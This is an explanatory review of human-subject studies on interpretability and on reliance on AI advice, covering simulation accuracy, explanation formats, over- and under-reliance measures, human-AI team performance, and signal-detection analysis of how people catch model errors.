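In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and had each of them work through three models. One was a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. For logistic regression, participants used a worksheet to multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. For a small neural network, the worksheet repeated a similar calculation for every unit. The inputs were labeled only with letters, such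 as a = −85, so participants couldn't use outside knowledge.

Participants then saw a slightly different input, such as a = −89, and had to give the new output. Their earlier calculations were still visible, but the worksheets had no blanks for new ones. Guessing would score 50% on either question. Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had really tried.

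| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People predicted the neural network's output for the changed input no better than chance (p = 0.78). For the original input, the difference between logistic regression and the network was too small to be evidence that either is easier to predict.

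The tree's lead is probably partly due to how the researchers presented it. Participants could trace a changed input through the flowchart as easily as the original one, but the worksheets for the other two models, which were long sums, had no space to redo the arithmetic. The study therefore compares presentation formats as much as it compares the three kinds of model.

Slack and colleagues also counted the arithmetic and logical steps a model needs for a given input. One of their trees takes 17 steps for one input and 32 for another, so a model may be easy to run for some inputs and hard for others. They pre-registered the hypotheses that more steps would mean more time and more errors. Time did rise with the number of steps, and some people spent over half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which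 suggests a limit of around 100 steps, but no tree or logistic regression in the study needed that many, so the failures could instead be due to the kind of model.

### What slows people down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues varied the complexity of one kind of model, the decision set, which is a collection of if-then rules. They made up rules about which meals or medicines would suit an alien. In an example from the study's technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), an alien gets dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

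In the three tasks, participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked one already on the screen, or decided whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was right. Of the 900 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, only 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis, so the results describe people who find logical rules fairly easy to follow.

New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, slowed people down the most. Each one added about 6 seconds to a correct answer, so going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds. Each extra rule added about 1 second, so answers took 8 to 9 seconds longer with the longest set (ten rules) than with the shortest (two). This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. The paper's text identifies that setting as meals, but the p values in its table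 suggest it was medicines. Repeating the same facts across several rules had no detectable effect.

Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules gave the conditions in full each time than when each concept had a name and a single definition. They had expected the opposite, and suspect that separate definitions make the rules harder to scan.

None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer over hard rules instead of getting them wrong. A worker with a queue of clients might not have the extra time. The questions about a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and people got more of them wrong.

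### Explaining models that are too big to run

Nobody can run a large neural network by hand, so its users have to rely on explanations. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One network predicted whether a film review was positive, and another used a table of facts about a person to predict whether their income was above $50,000.

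The students saw one of these displays:

- LIME's short list of weighted features
- Anchor, a rule that is usually enough to keep the output the same, such as the presence of one word
- a series of edits that ends by flipping the output, which the researchers called Decision Boundary
- Prototype, a similar past case, produced by a network designed to classify by similarity
- a composite of all four

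Without explanations, students predicted the output correctly for 62.7% of reviews and 70.7% of income records. Explanations changed those figures by the following numbers of percentage points, with the forward and counterfactual tests combined:

| Display | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
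| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME on income records produced a statistically significant gain (p = 0.014), with a margin of error of about ±9 points. A strict correction for the ten comparisons would raise that p value to 0.14. When the researchers grouped the results by type of test instead, Prototype improved accuracy on counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (p = 0.032) but reduced it on forward simulation by 2.6 points. The margins of error were wide throughout, so some of the other displays may help by a modest amount that the study could not detect.

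The study also had no group that completed both rounds without explanations, so some of LIME's gain could come from practice. However, the tiny changes for other displays suggest that practice helped little.

An accurate explanation may not help people predict what a model will do, as one failure shows. The network rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough to keep the rating positive. The researchers then replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the rating turned negative. Students needed to predict the rating without "bittersweet", but the explanation only covered reviews that contained it.

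Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind the output. The composite was among the highest rated in both tasks, yet it did not clearly improve accuracy. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. A weak link between ratings and accuracy is still possible, but these results give designers little reason to expect better predictions from choosing the display people like best.

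Some students said they struggled during the test to remember what they had learned. Separating learning from testing avoids giving away the answer, but it also makes the experiment partly a test of memory.

### Knowing something about a model without being able to predict it

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to design a test in which explanations were more likely to help. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The models are right nearly 90% of the time on this task, while people are right only about 60% of the time. One model was linear, with a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, an early language model from Google.

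The 173 participants spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. One test review followed every two training reviews, so that participants had less to remember. For each review, they guessed the model's output. They then edited the text to lower the model's confidence in that output, and watched the confidence change as they typed. During training, most groups also saw highlights on the words that an explanation marked as important. Participants earned a bonus for each correct guess and each output they flipped.

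Even so, none of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses. With the linear model, people who saw no explanations predicted 53.1% of outputs correctly, and people who saw the word weights after each training guess predicted 54.5%. With BERT, people predicted 57.1% correctly without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients, another feature attribution method.

One kind of explanation did help people edit reviews to change BERT's output. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed one group the linear model's 20 strongest words for each class, along with highlights based on its weights. On test reviews, where the word lists and highlights were no longer available, that group's edits lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average and flipped 31.6% of its outputs, compared with 9.2 points and 12.4% for people who had seen no explanation.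 But the group that had seen the explanations guessed BERT's output correctly only 55.7% of the time.

For the original linear model, the word weights lowered confidence by about 3 extra points at test. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the text gives p < 0.05 but the table gives a range that just includes zero.

The imitation model matched BERT's output on 88.2% of a separate set of reviews, so weights on single words contain most of the information needed to predict that output. People who learned some of those weights could use one or two of them to push the output in a chosen direction. But predicting the output requires weighing all the words in a review against each other, which few people can do in their heads. People can therefore score low on simulation even when an explanation taught them something. This also helps explain why visible weights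 improved prediction in the apartment experiments, where the model people predicted best had two weights, which stayed on the screen.

### Do a chatbot's own reasons help?

Since 2025, much of the research on simulation has moved to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers "yes" when asked if dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to answer "yes" when asked if starfish swim. If it answers "no", its explanation has misled the reader, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

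For longer outputs, a test should check whether people can predict some of the content, since they can't predict the exact wording. For example, a reader who learns that a model's news summaries include the key event can expect a summary about the Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well 28 volunteers could predict the answers of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and an altered version of the question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

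The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so the gain may be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but acknowledge that the sample was too small to draw firm conclusions about small effects. If the rise in confidence is real, it is worrying, because people became much surer of predictions that were hardly any better.

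The volunteers' notes suggest that they did best when the altered question depended on a criterion stated in the explanation. In other cases, a plausible detail misled them. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Results also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Accuracy rose by 6 points when they added background facts to a question, but hardly changed when a language model had written the new question.

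Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models as the predictors. The average gain was about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which was already better at predicting GPT-4 without help. On the questions that people also answered, the model predictor agreed with them only about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. A large gain for a model predictor is therefore poor evidence of a gain for people.

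The two largest recent results come from studies that used models as the predictors, and they conflict. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from all 18 of their models improved predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The 11 to 37% cut in errors is the same result measured by the other method. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer led to the same conclusion as explanations written for the user.

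*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) tested whether explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, helped five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. All five did as well with only the transcript of what the model had done as with the transcript and the explanation. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behaviour, and many of these claims were wrong. The paper suggests that its results may conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. If so, a company that wants to know whether its chatbot's explanations help would have to test them on the questions its own customers ask.

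*From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that asking a language model to explain itself can make its answers less accurate. A test that asks for an explanation with the answer may therefore measure slightly different behavior from what people get when they ask for the answer alone.

### Who needs to predict a model?

Some people have to work out a model's output themselves. A health worker with no computer, for example, might visit villages with a printed card and use it to decide which feverish children to send to hospital. Her simulation accuracy matters in itself, because if she misapplies the card to one child in five, one child in five gets a decision that the model did not make. Lage and colleagues' timings also matter here, since another 20 seconds for each child adds up over a long clinic.

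Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a machine. The lawyer may want to check the calculation and argue about how much the score would change if one fact about the client were different. A loan officer who advises applicants on what to change before they reapply also needs this kind of counterfactual simulation.

People can calculate a model's output without learning whether it is right. A measure of simulation compares their predictions with the model's output, not with the true answer. The health worker can follow her card perfectly and still send the wrong children to hospital if its designers fitted it to patients in another region. Researchers even design the experiments so that the true answer is unhelpful or unavailable, which keeps knowledge of the subject from inflating the scores. Hase and Bansal made the model wrong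 on half the cases, and Slack and colleagues used letters in place of real facts. Lage and colleagues' participants could work out which medicine the rules prescribed for an alien with a sore throat, but not whether it would work.

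## Do people follow the model when they should?

When the loan officer sees that the applicant's total is 7, which means a refusal, she can go along with it or overrule it. The health worker with her printed card may not have that choice. The loan officer needs to follow the score when it is right about the applicant and overrule it when it is wrong.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

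People's reliance on a model can differ from their trust in it. An officer may override a score she trusts, and she may follow one she distrusts, perhaps because her manager counts her overrides. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system.

How much people say they rely on an AI system is somewhat correlated with how often they follow its recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured both and found a correlation of 0.425, so people's answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. A questionnaire is therefore a weak substitute for watching what people do. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the short, visible model but didn't follow it any more closely.

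Appropriate reliance depends on a third fact, whether the advice was right. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice and act accordingly.

More trust is therefore not worth pursuing for its own sake. If it changes behaviour at all, it makes people accept more advice, and some of that advice will be wrong. Officers who trusted the score completely would also refuse the applicant whose late payments came from a failure in the bank's own computers. Extra trust helps when people have been rejecting too much good advice, which a designer can only find out by measuring.

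### Two users who both score 80

The two ways to go wrong each have a rate:

- over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice
- under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Ana accepts every answer. Ben accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones. Since each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one.

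| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Correct final answers | 80 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | 20/20 = 100% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Under-reliance | 0/80 = 0% | 10/80 = 12.5% |

An experiment that reported only accuracy would show no difference between Ana and Ben. But Ben can tell good advice from bad to some degree. If he had chosen the 20 answers to reject at random, he could have expected to reject 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones, for a score of 68. Ana may have the same ability, but she didn't use it.

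The difference shows up when the model changes. For a yes-or-no task:

accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of advice that is right, f is the share of right advice that the person follows, and r is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. Ben's f is 0.875 and his r is 0.5. Suppose the lender starts to serve a new region, where the model is right only 60% of the time. Ana's score falls to 60%. If Ben keeps the same habits, he scores 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 72.5%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, Ana scores 90% and Ben scores 83.75%.

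A more persuasive screen could make Ben act like Ana without anyone noticing, because the score would stay at 80. The lender would then have no one catching the model's mistakes that Ben used to catch.

Rates from different studies may not be comparable because they can have different denominators. Some papers report accepted wrong advice as a share of all cases, which would put Ben's over-reliance at 10% instead of 50%.

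### What would Ben have answered on his own?

Ben accepted ten wrong answers, but the model may not have misled him ten times. He might have made some of those mistakes without it. To find out, researchers ask for an answer before they show the advice, then ask again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues use the two answers to define a pair of measures:

- relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong first answer to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
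- relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right first answer against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Here is one possible history behind Ben's 80 correct answers:

| Model's advice | Ben's first answer | Cases | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |

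His relative AI reliance is 15/25, or 60%, and his relative self-reliance is 10/12, or 83%. His over-reliance rate of 50% counts all ten cases where he accepted wrong advice, but in eight of them he had already made the same mistake. He gave up a right answer to follow the model in only two.

Both measures leave out the cases where the first answer and the advice agree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that without an initial disagreement, nobody can clearly tell whether a person relied on the system. Excluding these cases makes sense if the aim is to isolate the model's influence. But the lender still made eight bad decisions in them, and the advice may have stopped Ben from reconsidering.

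Each measure also uses only some of the cases. Ben's relative self-reliance, for example, is based on just 12 of his 100 cases. In an experiment with 16 cases and four pieces of wrong advice, somebody whose first answers were right two-thirds of the time would supply fewer than three usable cases on average. Researchers therefore need many cases or many participants before they can say much about relative self-reliance.

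Other common measures leave out correctness. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the model's, which is 80% for Ben. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the model's answer. Ben disagreed at first in 37 cases and switched in 17, or 46%. Weight of advice, used in the third apartment experiment, measures how far people move toward the model's answer, but not whether they should.

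*Explain To Decide* (2023) summarizes a study by Schemmer and colleagues with 200 participants. Explanations affected how often people switched to right advice (relative AI reliance) but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples, alone or with feature-based explanations, were more likely to switch to right advice than people who saw only feature-based explanations. They were also less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates had wide ranges of uncertainty, and the range for the second effect was 1.0 to 24.6%.

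### Three names for the same behaviour

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies from two databases, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and found three views. Ten studies took the traditional view, in which the advice is compared with the final answer. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the dominance view, which is about whether the technology's influence on a person did good or harm.

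The labels can clash, as these six patterns from the review show:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
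| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In the first row, a person who drops a wrong answer for correct advice is relying appropriately under one view and "over-relying" under another, so two papers could report that a display increased over-reliance and mean opposite things. Under the traditional view, people also get credit for relying on advice that only matched what they already thought.

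The review found mixed results for attempts to improve appropriate reliance. It counts seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative one and six with no explicit effect. The helpful methods include second opinions, explanations structured as logical deductions, and designs that force people to think. The review lists feature-based explanations, similar examples and displays of the model's uncertainty under "no effect". Hard tasks and a poor first impression of the system made reliance less appropriate, though these are conditions people work under rather than methods for improving reliance.

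A tally like this ignores how large each effect was and how many people took part. A study counted as "no effect" could also be one where people gained on one measure and lost on the other, as in the 2024 experiment with similar examples. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI system instead of a real one. Raees and Papangelis also observe that the field pays less attention to under-reliance, which only eight studies measured, than to over-reliance, which 13 measured.

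### Are people and models better together?

If people followed a model exactly when they should, the two together would do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) checks how often the combination does better, using experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covers 74 papers, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since one experiment can test several displays or outcomes.

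They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A positive g means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
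| … when AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI system 73% and the combination 69%. For classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI system again scored 73%, and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the model, while people who are bad at it do worse than if they had always copied the model.

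*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the model is more accurate than the person, always following it raises the person's score, and it is then unclear why the person is needed, apart from legal and ethical reasons. A study that shows only that people do better with the model than alone may therefore have tested no more than whether they copy its answers.

The average also combines very different results, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues coded explain only part of the variation. They found no signs of publication bias in the comparison with the better of the two, but they did find some in the comparison with people alone, so the true benefit there may be smaller.

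Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give them less attention. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is premature, because most of the experiments gave people no way to learn when the model was wrong. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. In their reanalysis, the effect relative to the better of the person or the model alone was g = −0.31 when people got explanations without this feedback, and g = +0.30 when they got both.

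The second figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so papers with feedback may differ from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

In *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update covering newer systems, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to search for, screen and analyse papers on generative AI. The analysis included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but they again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35) in the 171 effect sizes that allowed this comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so the agents may have made errors that nobody caught.

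In this comparison, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This finding is exploratory, and it could arise without any improvement in people's judgement. Explanations that make people follow a model more often will raise their scores if the model is better than they are.

### Explanations written to persuade

Unlike a list of feature weights, the text a language model generates can be a fluent argument for an answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how such arguments affect people's decisions. They assigned 320 people to one of two tasks, predicting whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a threshold. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already dated when the study appeared, predicted the outcome of each case. One group saw only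 the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, displayed word by word as in a chatbot.

The researchers had pre-registered the hypothesis that more persuasion would make people follow the model more and decide less accurately. Reliance on the model differed between the displays (p = 0.03) but did not rise steadily with persuasion, and accuracy did not differ detectably (p = 0.44). People followed the model significantly more with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but the effect seemed to weaken with the extreme version, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

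Following GPT-4o more often did not make people more accurate, even though the model was right on roughly 67 to 76% of the cases. To find out why, the researchers looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the gap looked smaller when people saw explanations, because many of the extra predictions they followed were wrong. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive text. These analyses were exploratory.

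The study also shows that adding feedback to explanations does not guarantee more accurate decisions. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, and the explanations still did not improve their accuracy. However, they made only 20 test decisions each, which may be too few to learn where a model tends to be wrong.

### A higher score without better judgement

In an experiment from November 2026, explanations did raise people's scores. For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with photographs and technical details. GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, had assessed every listing in advance, and three car experts had set the right answers. The researchers selected listings so that the model was right on 75% of them.

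All participants saw the model's overall verdict. Half also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. Within each half, some people also saw written explanations.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
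| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (p = 0.025, pre-registered one-sided test). The gain came from people following correct advice more often, in 74.6% of cases with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515).

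The bottom row of the table shows how a score can rise without better judgement. With only the overall verdict, people rejected 44% of wrong advice and 32% of right advice, a gap of 12 points. With both additions they rejected 35% and 23%, again a gap of about 12 points. They agreed more often but were hardly any better at choosing when to disagree. Agreeing more often raised the score because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. Agreeing every time would have scored 75%, well above every group in the experiment.

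Mishra and colleagues call their main outcome "appropriate reliance", but measure it as the share of correct final decisions. Ana and Ben score the same on that measure, so the researchers also report the separate rates. They conclude that neither addition helped people tell right advice from wrong.

There is less evidence about wrong advice than about right advice, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts. The results are compatible with explanations lowering the odds of rejecting wrong advice by up to 31% or raising them by up to 20%. Participants also didn't give their own answer before seeing the model's, so the experiment can't show how often they changed their minds because of the model.

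The separate verdicts had a clearer downside, because people who saw them rejected wrong advice less often, in 35.8% of cases instead of 41.9% (p = 0.040). The drop came from listings where the photograph verdict and the technical verdict agreed. Showing both verdicts on those listings cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, but it changed almost nothing when the verdicts disagreed. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although the model was by design right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not.

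### Making people think first

People who are told more about the model may still not think about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, an idea from research on medical decisions. It means designing the process so that people have to stop and think. In one version, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's advice. In others, they had to wait for the advice or ask for it.

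These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones. Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing helped people more if they scored high on Need for Cognition, which measures how motivated someone is to do demanding mental work.

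Asking for an answer first is also how most researchers measure reliance. In 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, people decided, saw the advice and could then revise their decision. This procedure resembles one of the treatments for over-reliance, so an officer who sees the score and the application together might over-rely more than the participants in those studies did.

Partial explanations are a milder form of cognitive forcing that leaves some of the work to the reader. In 2025, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested them on two tasks. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

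### What it costs to check

Accepting a model's advice unchecked is sometimes a reasonable choice rather than a sign of laziness or bias. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. In their experiments, people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance under some of these conditions, an effect many earlier studies had failed to find.

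Raees and Papangelis give the example that people are less likely to accept bad advice about an email to their boss than about whether a tweet sounds positive, because a mistake in the email would have worse consequences for them. Most experiments on reliance use low-stakes tasks like judging the tweet, so they may overstate how much a professional would over-rely on a model for a decision that matters to her, although she also has less time to check its advice if clients are waiting.

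On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the model's answer easier than working one out from scratch. A 2024 Microsoft review of about 50 papers similarly lists explanations that focus on verification among the methods that help. Mishra and colleagues give the same reason for their result, saying that their explanations described how the model had reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car.

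The loan officer's screen could show "late payments: 2, +6 points", so she would know where the points came from. If it also linked each late payment to the bank's record for that day, she could see in a few seconds that the computers had been down.

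## Do people notice when the model is wrong?

An officer who can open the bank's record for each late payment has a fair chance of noticing that the applicant's total of 7 is wrong. But the number of wrong outputs she overrules is a poor measure of how well she notices them, because she could overrule every wrong output simply by overruling everything.

### Noticing errors and being ready to overrule

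Signal detection theory separates the ability from the readiness. It grew out of work on radar, where an operator had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. For a person working with a model, the thing to detect is a wrong output, and two rates describe how she does:

- hit rate = wrong outputs overruled / all wrong outputs
- false-alarm rate = right outputs overruled / all right outputs

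The hit rate is 100% minus over-reliance, and the false-alarm rate is under-reliance under another name. The theory adds an account of how they are connected. Every output raises some suspicion. Wrong outputs raise more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the person overrules whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, both rates go up. To get more hits without more false alarms, she needs wrong outputs to look more different from right ones. The measure of that difference is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

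d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who overrules right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. The threshold has a measure of its own, and a higher value means more reluctance to overrule:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

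Ben, who overruled 10 of 20 wrong outputs and 10 of 80 right ones, has a d′ of 0 − (−1.15), or 1.15. Here he is beside two invented colleagues who can tell wrong outputs from right ones about as well as he can:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant colleague | 31% | 5% | 1.15 | 1.07 | 82 |
| Ben | 50% | 12.5% | 1.15 | 0.58 | 80 |
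| Suspicious colleague | 69% | 26% | 1.14 | 0.07 | 73 |

The reluctant colleague scores best because the model is right 80 times out of 100. If it were right only half the time, the order would reverse, with scores of about 63, 69 and 72. The best threshold therefore depends on how often the model errs and how serious each kind of mistake is. A higher d′ helps whatever the model's accuracy. Ana's d′ cannot be calculated because she never overruled the model, and z(0%) is infinite.

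In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, d′ was about 0.3 with the plain display and about 0.35 with both additions, so the scores were higher mostly because participants were more reluctant to overrule the model.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Most experiments on error detection use lay people and toy tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) instead ran two experiments with people doing versions of their own jobs.

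In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per picture. A model gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. They randomly assigned some workers to see only the score and the others to also see a heatmap of where the model suspected a defect. All the workers had a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

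In 2024, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. The design was otherwise much the same. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the radiologists' accuracy on X-rays with lesions and their accuracy on X-rays without them. This keeps the many easy X-rays without lesions from dominating the result.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
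|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group took longer to decide. The last two rows come from putting the group averages into the formulas, not from the paper, and take the false-alarm rate as 100% minus the percentage of correct outputs that people followed.

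The two gains look alike in the first row but differ in the last two. The workers got better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, while their threshold for overruling the model hardly changed. They overruled more wrong outputs (p = 0.007) and fewer right ones (p = 0.011). The radiologists' d′ barely changed, but they became less ready to overrule the model. With heatmaps they accepted more of both its right and wrong outputs, which helped because most of the outputs were right. The paper gives no p value for the drop in wrong outputs overruled, and the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

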